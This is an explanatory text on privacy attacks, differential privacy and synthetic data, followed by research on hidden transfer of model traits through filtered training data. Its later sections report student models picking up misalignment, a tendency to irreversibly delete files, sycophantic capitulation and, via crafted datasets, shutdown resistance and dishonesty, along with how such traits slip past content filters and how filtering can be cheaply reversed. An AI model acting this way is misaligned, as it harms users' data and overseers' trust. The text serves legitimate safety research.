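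Abowd and colleagues did this for the whole country with 34 tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, exactly one set of records fitted the tables, with most adult ages grouped into bands of a few years. An outsider can establish this from the published tables alone, and so know that the reconstruction matches the Bureau's confidential file. An earlier run without two of the tables gave a figure of 83 million, so adding two tables that each looked harmless exposed another 14 million people.

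The reconstructed records had no names, so the team linked them by block, sex and age to lists that did, to infer each named person's race and ethnicity. With commercial marketing lists from around 2010, they made 166 million inferences, of which 68 million (41%) agreed with the person's real census answers. With names and ages as accurate as the census's, they made 268 million inferences, of which 78% agreed.

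Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, had already objected to an earlier account of this work because the Bureau had never compared its results with guessing. When they filled simulated blocks with random people, a randomly chosen combination of age and sex matched somebody on the block 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right in 77.8% of cases. Combining the two would produce matches by chance about 41% of the time, not far below the 46.5% the Bureau had reported. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, added that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so there was no reason to believe the one the Bureau had picked.

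Muralidhar's objection fails for the 97 million people in blocks with only one possible reconstruction. Even nationwide, no alternative reconstruction could differ in more than about 20% of the records. The objection about chance is stronger, because Abowd and colleagues tested the simple guess themselves, and with the commercial lists it was right 46% of the time, more often than their attack was.

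Abowd and colleagues reply that average accuracy is the wrong measure. On a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, guessing "white" for everybody is right 90% of the time but always wrong about the Asian resident, whereas an exact reconstruction is right about all ten. They therefore looked at people whose race or ethnicity differed from their block's majority and who were the only person of their age and sex on the block. The exactly reconstructed blocks contained 3.4 million such people. The attack could infer their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, while guessing the majority would be wrong for all of them.

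This answers the claim that the attack is no better than chance. Ruggles and Van Riper's own simulation also did far worse than the Bureau on blocks with fewer than ten people (2.6% against just over 20%). But 3.4 million is about 1% of the population, and most of the 68 million correct inferences reflect little more than the fact that neighbours tend to resemble each other. Ruggles and Van Riper also doubt that anyone would go to such trouble to learn a stranger's race, which is often easy to find out. The census tables contain more private information, such as whether a couple is of the same sex or a child is adopted, but Abowd and colleagues did not try to reconstruct it.

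The Bureau's reply depends on comparing what an outsider can infer when a person's record is in the data with what they could infer without it. Differential privacy uses that comparison to define privacy.

### A bound on what one record can change

Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy in 2006. Take a randomized process $M$ that reads a dataset and produces an output, which might be a number, a table or a trained model. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that are the same except that one of them has an extra person's record. The process is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

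$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The inequality must also hold when the datasets with and without the person are swapped. A smaller epsilon ($\varepsilon$) makes the bound stronger. Delta is a small allowance for failure, usually less than one divided by the number of people in the data. In the simplest version it is zero.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the number of its patients with HIV. Maria's employer knows the records of all the other patients, 37 of whom have HIV, and wants to know about Maria. The true count is 38 if her record is in the file and she has HIV, and 37 otherwise, so the employer could work out which is the case from an exact count.

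Instead, the hospital adds a random whole number. The number is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, and +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and the probability keeps halving with each further step from 0.

| Published count | Probability if the true count is 38 | Probability if the true count is 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 37 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 38 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 39 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

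In every row, one probability is exactly twice the other, and the pattern continues in both directions. The process therefore satisfies the definition with $e^{\varepsilon} = 2$, or $\varepsilon \approx 0.69$. Whatever count the hospital publishes, the employer's odds that Maria's record added one to it can at most double. If the employer initially thought there was a 10% chance, the published count can raise this to at most about 18%. The published count is still within 2 of the true count five times out of six.

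The calculation already assumed the worst case, in which the employer has every record except Maria's, so the hospital did not have to guess what the employer knew. Unlike the protection of a k-anonymous table, the bound does not depend on which other lists a recipient has.

The randomness is essential. Suppose a process always gives the same output for the same data, and adding Maria's record changes that output. Then the new output has probability 1 with her record and 0 without it, and no value of $\varepsilon$ makes $1 \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0$ true. A process without randomness can satisfy the definition with $\delta = 0$ only if it gives the same output for every dataset, which makes it useless.

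It also follows that nobody can check for differential privacy by reading the output. If a hospital publishes the number 38, it may have added random noise that happened to be zero, or it may have added no noise, and only the process distinguishes the two cases. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, describe privacy in this sense as a property of the computation. Even an exact copy of somebody's record in the output need not break the guarantee, they point out, because the process might have produced it by chance without that person's data. To verify a claim of differential privacy, an auditor needs the algorithm, the code and an account of how often the holder ran it. Researchers have found subtle bugs even in well-reviewed privacy software. An auditor can expose a false claim by attacking the output and succeeding more often than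 the guarantee allows, but failed attacks do not prove that the guarantee holds.

### What follows from the definition

Nothing done to the output of a differentially private process can weaken the bound unless it uses the original data again. If a recipient applies a function $f$ to the output, $f(M(D))$ lands in a set $T$ exactly when $M(D)$ lands in the set of outputs that $f$ sends to $T$. The definition covers every set of outputs, so it covers this one. This property, called post-processing, applies to joining the output with a voter list, training a model on it, or running an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

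Each further release from the same data weakens the guarantee, because privacy losses add up, a property called composition. If the hospital published its HIV count twice with fresh noise, the two factors of 2 would multiply to 4, and the epsilons would add to about 1.39. After 100 publications, the employer could average the counts and get within a few tenths of the true number, which would be enough to settle the question about Maria. By then the guaranteed factor would be $2^{100}$, too large to offer any protection. Dinur and Nissim had found the same danger in publishing many statistics, but differential privacy lets a data holder track the total epsilon and stop before it gets too large. Composition also helps patients like Alice, whose diagnosis came out because two hospitals had published separately anonymized tables. If each hospital had released its data with $\varepsilon = 0.5$,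 her total epsilon would have been at most 1, even if neither hospital knew of the other.

Simple addition is often too pessimistic. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, give a tighter formula. For *k* uses of a process with $\delta = 0$, the total is at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')} + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

if the holder accepts a failure allowance of $\delta'$. Ten thousand uses at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ add up to 100 by the simple rule. With an allowance of one in a million, the formula gives about 6.3. Training a model takes thousands of steps, each of which reads the data, so without this saving a differentially private model would hardly be possible.

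Differential privacy protects a group less than it protects one person. If *k* people's records are changed one at a time, each change multiplies the probabilities by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so all the changes together multiply them by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. A bound of $\varepsilon$ for one person therefore becomes $k\varepsilon$ for the group. At the hospital's setting, the factor is 32 for a family of five, which gives them little protection, and $2^{1000}$ for a thousand patients, which gives them effectively none. A useful count can't avoid this, because it has to change visibly when a thousand HIV cases are added to the file.

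The same arithmetic applies when one person appears more than once. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a person with two accounts on a service that protects each account with $\varepsilon = 1$. Across both accounts, that person's protection is $\varepsilon = 2$. The holder therefore has to say what counts as one "record" (for example, a message, an account, or everything a person ever contributed), because the same epsilon can mean very different levels of protection depending on the definition.

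By design, differential privacy still lets people learn facts about the population. In the 2020 census, 96.7% of the residents of Lincoln County, West Virginia, identified as white, so anyone who knows that a woman lives there can guess her race and will probably be right. Abowd and colleagues do not count this as a breach, because the guess would be just as good if she had never filled in the form. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* argues similarly against the Bureau that guessing a resident's race from the block's majority is what census data are for, so a method that does no better is not an attack. Both sides of the census dispute accept the distinction between learning about a population and learning about a person, but they disagree about which inferences belong in each category.

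Dwork and Moni Naor proved that, under very general conditions, no stronger definition of privacy could forbid all harmful inferences unless the data were useless. In their example, the radio presenter Terry Gross wants to keep her height secret, but a recipient of the data knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals very little until somebody publishes the average height of Lithuanian women, at which point the recipient can work out hers. Adding a little noise to the average would barely help, and removing her from the data would not help either, since she need not be in it.

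The same argument applies to any useful release, because a useful release tells people something they did not know. Some recipient could hold a clue that reveals someone's secret when combined with the new fact, and the data holder cannot rule out every such recipient without withholding the fact from everybody. Differential privacy guarantees each person only that taking part will make little difference to what anyone learns about them.

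### The costs

Noise that hardly affects a large count can make a small one useless. An error of 2 is negligible in a city with 40,000 diabetic patients, but a village with three could be reported as having five. Unusual people need the most noise to hide them, and statistics about them are also the most distorted by it. Ganev and De Cristofaro cite evidence from the US census that the noise distorted counts for small and minority communities more than others, which could affect their funding.

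Epsilon is hard to choose. Ponomareva and colleagues call values under 1 strong and values under 10 reasonable, and Ganev and De Cristofaro report that many real deployments use values between 1 and 20. But at $\varepsilon = 10$ the bound is a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which is loose enough to allow a recipient to go from a one-in-a-thousand suspicion about someone to 96% certainty. At $\varepsilon = 20$ the factor is about 485 million.

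Real attackers usually learn far less than the bound allows. To get close to it, researchers have had to give the attacker full access to the model and train the model on only two or three records plus one very distinctive target. So a release with $\varepsilon = 10$ may well be safe in practice. But the evidence for this comes largely from attacks that people have tried, and a certificate was meant to avoid depending on such evidence. The proof alone gives much assurance only when $\varepsilon$ is small.

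The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, and the dispute shifted from reconstruction to the published figures. Ruggles (2024), in *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong*, complains that the new method deliberately adds error to every population statistic for places smaller than a state, including cities and counties. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) argues that the Bureau exaggerated the risk in its old tables, committed to the new method so early that it could not turn back, and ended up with "neither privacy nor accuracy". Abowd and colleagues compared the method with stronger swapping and with withholding more tables, and found that these alternatives either failed to stop reconstruction or did too much damage to the statistics states need to draw electoral districts.

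The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) treats confidentiality as important but not overriding. That position is sensible, but it doesn't determine how much noise is acceptable in a county's statistics, and no theorem could. The reconstruction results do imply that an agency can't publish billions of exact statistics and keep the records secret, whatever method it uses. It has to give up some accuracy, some tables or some confidentiality. A recent US government directive forbids adding any noise to such statistics, which rules out both differential privacy and swapping, a method the Census Bureau had used for census publications since 1990.

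### Artificial records about real people

Instead of publishing noisy tables, a holder can train a generator on the real records and publish artificial ones that imitate them. The generator can memorize real records and reproduce them, though a European Commission research centre has argued that an attack is "virtually impossible" because no row in the new file belongs to anybody. The holder therefore still needs some reason to believe that the file is safe, and can again get one in two ways, by inspecting the artificial records or by putting a bound on the process that makes them.

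Inspecting synthetic data usually means computing a similarity score. The vendor withholds some real records from the generator and measures how close they are to its training records. The file passes if the synthetic records are no closer to the training records than the withheld ones are. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that about half of the leading vendors rely on such scores alone, and that many published generators are also checked only this way.

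They also describe two small files that pass all three of the most popular scores. In the first, the "artificial" records are exact copies of real records that the vendor had kept aside. The file passes because those same real records set the standard for how far artificial records should be from the training data. The second file contains slightly altered copies of the records of three unusual people in the training data, plus 70 copies of a single point in the middle. It passes because the scores are based on averages and the closest 5% of records, and the three altered copies make up only 4% of the file. Nobody would seriously publish either file, but the fact that both pass shows that the scores don't measure what people need them to measure.

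The scores can even cause leaks. A vendor computes each score from the real records and shows it to the customer, so it amounts to an accurate answer to a question about those records. Customers can request as many new files and scores as they like. Researchers have used these scores to reconstruct training records, much as Dinur and Nissim would have predicted.

A privacy filter checks artificial records one at a time and deletes those that look too much like a real person's. Koeken, Ziller and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Consistency*, tested a published filter on artificial chest X-rays. The filter is a neural network that learns to recognize when two images come from the same patient. It rejects any artificial image whose resemblance to a training image exceeds a threshold. On real images, it had distinguished same-patient pairs from different-patient pairs almost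 perfectly.

Koeken and colleagues tested whether the filter would catch copies by prompting the image generator with the exact descriptions from its training data, which tends to make it produce near-duplicates. The filter matched 8,656 of the resulting images to the right patient but let 775 of them through, including some that were visibly the same X-ray. It caught the other 91% largely because it rejected most images. Depending on the version, it also rejected 77% to 84% of real X-rays from patients who had never been in the training data.

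Koeken and colleagues tested ten filters of the same design, trained from different random starting points, and found that all ten agreed on fewer than half of 100,000 artificial images. In one version, no two filters named the same patient as the closest match for 72,466 of the images. The study used one collection of X-rays and one family of filters, and a better filter may exist. The results still cast doubt on judging a filter by its accuracy on real examples, since this one had a nearly perfect score.

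Checking synthetic data for resemblance to real data may miss leaks. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, studied dataset distillation, which is different from model distillation. It compresses a large set of images into a small artificial set that trains a model almost as well. The artificial images often look like noise. Chen and colleagues trained models on them and used the way the error fell during training to predict which kind of model the data holder had used. They then trained a model of the same kind, used it to infer which real images had been in the original collection, and recovered some sensitive ones. A reviewer who compared the noisy images with the real ones would have seen nothing wrong. An ordinary generator may leak much less, because these distillation methods deliberately shape the artificial images so that training on them follows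 the same path as training on the real ones.

The alternative is to make the generator itself differentially private. The usual method changes how it learns from each batch of $B$ examples. If $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$ (the direction in which that example pushes the weights), the training software uses

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} + \text{noise}\right)$$

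in place of the plain average. The division shortens any gradient longer than $C$, so no single example can push the weights far, and random noise of a size proportional to $C$ hides the push that remains. Composition gives the total loss over all the steps. By post-processing, the holder can then generate any amount of artificial data at no further cost, and delete or keep whatever they like.

For tables, this technology is mature after two decades of research, and the British and Israeli governments have used it to release census data. Text is harder, and Ponomareva and colleagues, in their July 2026 survey, describe the field for text and images as "very much still nascent". Fine-tuning a language model with differential privacy produces the best private text if the data holder has enough data and computing power, but it is much slower than ordinary training and the noise lowers quality.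 Other methods add randomness when an existing model generates text, rather than during training. In practice, people often settle for a large epsilon and then attack the result to see what private information they can extract.

Text also makes it hard to say whom a record belongs to. An email has a sender and often several recipients, and a family may discuss one member's illness in dozens of messages. A guarantee for each email does little to protect a secret that appears in all of them. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting everything a user contributed, or a larger unit, wherever possible. But fine-tuning a language model with such a guarantee typically takes at least tens of thousands of units. A large company can easily find that many users, but a group of hospitals that wanted to protect each hospital's patients as a single unit would need tens of thousands of hospitals.

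## Do a model's traits survive content filtering of its outputs?

Researchers have filtered training examples so strictly that the remaining ones could hardly mention a trait, then checked whether the student model picked it up anyway.

### Owls in number sequences

Cloud and colleagues first tested data made up only of numbers. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A typical prompt gave three numbers and asked for up to ten more, each of at most three digits. They threw out every answer that broke the format, which removed 23% to 38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the remaining lists and asked it 50 questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word."

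The student trained on numbers from the teacher with the owl instruction chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Another student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, controlled for the effect of training on numbers. The lists can contain a pattern that no reader would notice, because ten numbers of up to three digits allow about $10^{30}$ different lists, or 100 bits of information, and the owl instruction only has to make some lists slightly more likely than others. Other animals and trees gave similar results, although researchers still dispute how reliably the effect appears in other models.

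Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from these teachers' lists, but the students still became misaligned. In another experiment, the teachers wrote out their reasoning on maths problems. One teacher was misaligned because it had been trained to write insecure code, which can make a model behave worse in many other areas. The researchers kept only solutions with correct answers and reasoning that showed no misalignment. The misaligned teacher's student still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while the students of aligned teachers did not.

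Reasoning has much more content than a list of numbers, so the filter might have missed something. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to classify the data by trait, put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait, and read many examples. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait, and the researchers concluded that the signal lies in statistical patterns unrelated to the meaning of the text. However, a better test might still detect the trait.

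### An agent that deletes files

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a potentially damaging trait in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They fine-tuned an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 150 tasks in which the correct response was to delete or terminate something. This model, the teacher, then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing the files in a directory. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words like "delete", "purge" and "wipe".

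The researchers trained a second copy of Llama on the remaining plans. They gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could either destroy something or take a milder step. It chose destruction first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The 35.5% is an average of three training runs, which gave 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%, so the exact figure means little.

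Part of the increase came from the teacher's terse style rather than the trait. The teacher's plans went straight to one action, and a student that copies this habit will sometimes choose a destructive one. Two students trained on similarly terse plans from harmless teachers chose destruction 6.9% and 16.4% of the time. Dang and colleagues therefore ran a further test in which the agents could investigate before acting. The biased teacher's student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of these episodes, compared with 11.2% and 5.4% for the two control students and 6.4% for the original model.

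The researchers then added a stricter filter. A larger model read each surviving plan and flagged any hint of disposal, with instructions to flag the plan if unsure. It caught all five destructive test plans the researchers had written, but flagged only 1 of the 1,200 real plans. Students trained without that plan chose destruction 41.8% of the time, so the extra filter did not help.

The keyword filter may have helped to transmit the trait. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, but almost none of the harmless teachers' plans. In one run, only 22 of the 60 original tasks still had any plans. Which tasks were missing depended on the trait, so the gaps could have carried information about it. Cohen's attack on k-anonymity similarly used the software's choice of what to hide. This can't be the whole explanation, because the trait also passed between larger models when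 the filter kept most of the data. The surviving plans were more cautious than those of a harmless teacher, so a student that copied only the visible choices should have become safer.

### Faithful paraphrases

Number lists and one-line plans are unusual training data. Ordinary prose can reveal a teacher model's trait in many more ways, and a filter may miss some. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tried to rule out such clues by fixing the text's content in advance.

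Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 plain sentences that avoided animals, such as "The software update greatly improved system performance." The teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, instructed to love a particular animal. Its only task was to reword each sentence without changing the meaning, so it could choose the words but not the subject.

A second model scored each paraphrase's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded everything that scored 0.95 or less. This was very strict, because a score of 0.9 to 0.95 meant the paraphrase was near-perfect with one trivial difference. They also dropped any paraphrase that contained a word associated with the animal, such as "ocean", "swim" and "sonar" for dolphins, or even "sharp" and "vision" for eagles. A stronger model then rescored the dolphin and eagle paraphrases and rejected only about 2% of those the second model had accepted. Gisler and colleagues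 read the rejected ones and found no systematic change of meaning.

Each student was a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on 10,000 paraphrases. The table shows how much more often it named its teacher's favourite animal than did a student whose teacher had no favourite. In the last column, the sentences being paraphrased insulted the animal, as in "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing."

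| Teacher's favourite | Gain from unrelated sentences (percentage points) | Gain from insulting sentences (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | not tested |

Only two of the five animals showed strong effects, and the owl, which had shown a strong effect with numbers, showed no clear effect. For dolphins and eagles, though, the effect was similar whether the sentences left the animal out or were negative about it. Training a student model on thousands of complaints about dolphins could increase its preference for them.

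Frequent mentions of dolphins alone do not seem to make the student name them more often. When a teacher with no favourite paraphrased the same insults, its student named dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the untrained model, a difference that could be chance. Softened insults are also unlikely to explain gains of 13 to 18 points. The second judge checked for them and found seven in its sample of the dolphin teacher's accepted paraphrases (0.3%) and two in the eagle teacher's (0.1%). In one case, a sentence in favour of taking money away from dolphins became one in favour of giving them more.

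Subtler differences in tone are harder to exclude. The dolphin teacher's paraphrases of the unrelated sentences used "enjoy" eight times and "harmony" six times, while the neutral teacher's used each word once. These counts are tiny, and the most uneven words in 10,000 paraphrases will include some that are uneven by chance. Still, no human checked the paraphrases as a whole, and Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that slight differences in meaning may remain. They also point out that the insults had little influence on the student, since even a neutral teacher's paraphrases of them did not make it like dolphins less. Text that argued against a preference more effectively might block the transfer.

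### When the teacher writes nothing

A model can influence another model's training without writing any of the text. Developers often train on preference data, which pairs each prompt with two responses and a label marking one as better. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Often, a language model supplies the labels.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had an unbiased student model write five number lists for each prompt. A judge model that had been told to love a certain animal then labelled one list as preferred and another as dispreferred. Training the student on these pairs increased its preference for the animal, and training it with the labels reversed decreased that preference. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas.

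Magistrali and colleagues describe this as sending one bit per example. But the judge also chose which two of the five lists to use, and there are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst from five, so a fairer count is up to about four bits. That is still far less than the 100 bits available in a list of ten numbers. A filter that reads the responses cannot detect the judge's signal, because the student wrote them all before the judge saw them.

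Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect when the student learned only from scores. The student wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, a judge with a favourite animal scored them, and training made the high-scoring attempts more likely. Of 48 combinations of model, animals and type of list, 17 showed a statistically reliable shift. The shifts were small. A fairly typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several cases the student's answers stayed the same. When the judges instead favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these tendencies did reach the student's answers.

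A model can pick up a trait from data that no biased model generated. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) used a model that had been given a target behaviour to help select subsets of existing preference data, which people had collected to train helpful assistants. Depending on the subset, students trained on it answered in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish, or took on the persona of an evil ruler. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes with the same title, report that the researchers first removed examples directly related to the behaviour. The same subset could affect models from different families.

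Aden-Ali and colleagues' explanation is that most examples have a very slight connection to almost any behaviour, and many slight connections in the same direction add up. Suppose each example pushes a model towards Spanish by 1 unit on average, but the push varies randomly by about 50 units between examples. Nobody could detect the average push in a single example. Over 10,000 examples, the pushes add up to 10,000 units, while the random variation grows only with the square root of the number of examples, to 5,000. Over 40,000 examples, the pushes add up to 40,000 units and the variation grows to 10,000.

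Any filter that considers examples individually can therefore correctly judge each one harmless and still pass a harmful dataset, much as the census tables were harmless individually but not together.

### Sycophancy in a real training pipeline

Most of the traits in these experiments are toy preferences, such as a liking for dolphins. Researchers use them because they are easy to measure and harmless if they spread, but developers are not very worried about models acquiring them. The experiments with misalignment and file deletion are more relevant, although the researchers created those teacher models for the experiments.

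In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a harmful trait that arose by accident in OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training data and the versions from each stage of training. The researchers asked each version 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then pushed back with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before training on preference data and 32% of the time afterwards.

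In nearly half of the preference data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all the preferred responses, and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote all the rejected ones. The developers wanted the student to learn from the difference in quality, but the large model was also 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. The student's sycophancy rate was 35% after training on only this part of the data. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6%, although the text was exactly the same.

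They repeated the training with 15 pairs of teachers. If $s_C$ is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the chosen responses and $s_R$ is the rate of the one that wrote the rejected responses, then

$$\ln\left(\frac{s_C}{s_R}\right)$$

accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the students' sycophancy ($R^2 = 0.76$). Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so some of this may reflect a student becoming more like a large model in general. Even so, a developer could have predicted much of the outcome from the choice of teachers, without reading any of the data.

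Reading the data would have helped much less. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and the assistant did not give up a correct answer in any of them. A language model classified 5.9% of the preferred responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance, so the labels did not reward agreement in general. When just one of the two responses accepted a false claim by the user, that response was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time, so the visible content should, if anything, have taught the student to resist false claims.

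Blank and colleagues also tried a more sophisticated filter, which uses the model's internal activity to find the examples most responsible for a change in behaviour. In earlier work, removing 30,000 examples with this method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Here, removing 60,000 did not reduce the sycophancy. Training on a random 75,000 examples produced the full effect, so a developer could discard more than 70% of the data and still get an equally sycophantic model.

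This study is less tightly controlled than those that used numbers as training data, and its text may still contain hints of sycophancy. It covers only two families of student models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and one kind of sycophancy. But its data came from a working training pipeline, and the teachers were ordinary models that nobody had made sycophantic on purpose.

Commercial developers have had similar surprises. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset on business skills that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. That may have had nothing to do with a teacher's traits, but it shows how hard it is to predict what data will do. Ye and colleagues generated 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary training data but induce unexpected behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers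 who examined 64 of these datasets identified the behaviour each would induce 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time, so human readers are not the best filter available.

### What content filters do remove

Content filters are much better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at keeping traits out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the data before pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on one of the two main tests of this knowledge, and they did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

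The filtered models also resisted relearning the knowledge through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a page about something else may contain a sentence of medical advice. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering. The filtered model scored near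 chance on questions from medical licensing exams but showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew.

The effects of filtering can be cheap to reverse. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences with the viral ones removed. This weakened the models' predictions about viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely intact, but further training on viral sequences restored the lost ability for about $80. They estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. The low cost matters a great deal if anyone can download the model, but less to a developer who only wants to keep something out of its own student model and has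 no reason to put it back.

Filters can remove knowledge because the text that teaches it usually has to state it. A model that never reads about a virus will have trouble answering detailed questions about it, whoever wrote the rest of its training data. Filters should also be able to remove traits that the text displays openly. In one of their smaller experiments, Dang and colleagues used a teacher that habitually gave every user full access to files. They replaced each such command in its transcripts with a more restrictive one before training a student on them. The teacher's first permission command granted full access in 43 of 84 tasks, and the student's in 2 of 26, too few to distinguish from chance.

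Knowledge filters can also work despite some mistakes. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could work well if they set it to remove more text, though this also removed some harmless biology text. But a developer who tried this with the OLMo 3 data would have to discard most of the dataset before the sycophancy began to fall.

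## What decides whether a student model picks up the trait?

Experiments with filtered data have given uneven results. When a teacher model was instructed to love owls, the trait passed to the student through number lists but not clearly through paraphrases, and the results of the file-deletion experiment varied widely between training runs. The outcome depends partly on the content of the data, but also on the student's starting weights, how the developer trains it, and even the instructions it gets during testing.

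### A theorem about shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain how number lists can transmit a trait. Suppose a teacher and a student begin with identical weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights a short distance. If the student takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, that step cannot move it away from the teacher overall. This is true for any inputs, including ones unrelated to what the teacher learned.

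Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write the core of the argument as

$$\Delta\theta_S \propto J^{\top}J\,\Delta\theta_T.$$

Here $\Delta\theta_T$ is the change in the teacher's weights and $\Delta\theta_S$ is the student's first step. The matrix $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly, so $J\Delta\theta_T$ is the change in the teacher's outputs. Multiplying by $J^{\top}$ turns that back into a change of weights. The dot product of the two movements shows whether they point the same way:

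$$\Delta\theta_T \cdot \Delta\theta_S \propto \lVert J\Delta\theta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's training left its outputs on these inputs unchanged, in which case the student has nothing to imitate and does not change.

A model with two weights shows what the theorem leaves open. Its output is $\theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2$. The teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0), and training moves the teacher to (1, 2). The student then trains to match the teacher on a single input, (1, −1). The teacher outputs 1 − 2 = −1 and the student outputs 0, so the student has to lower its output. Gradient descent lowers the first weight and raises the second by the same amount. After a small step, the student is at (−0.1, 0.1), and its distance from the teacher has fallen from 2.236 to 2.195.

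But the student's first weight has gone down, while the teacher's went up. If a trait depends on the first weight alone, the student now has slightly less of it than before. Further training on the same input lowers that weight further, until the student reaches (−0.5, 0.5) and matches the teacher's output exactly. So the theorem guarantees that the student moves towards the teacher overall, but not that it picks up any given trait. Cloud and colleagues also show that the step tends to make the student better at the task the teacher trained on, but a trait such as misalignment can be a side effect of training on a different task.

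Language models show a similar lack of precision. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that numbers from a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75% of 900 such tests, each with 30 possible answers, another answer gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's answer still came first in 25% of tests, compared with about 3% if the gains had been random.

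The theorem covers only one small step of training. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the tendency lasts over many steps, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that don't correspond to any digit. The teacher learns to read digits. The student starts with the same weights as the teacher but sees only random noise, and it learns to match the teacher's three spare outputs. It still reads 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

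At each of roughly 300 steps, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would most improve its digit reading. The cosine between the two averaged 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation, but it was positive in 78% of the steps. When the researchers removed this slight agreement from the training, the student matched the spare outputs as well as before, but its accuracy fell to 10%, so the small bias repeated over those steps had produced the whole effect.

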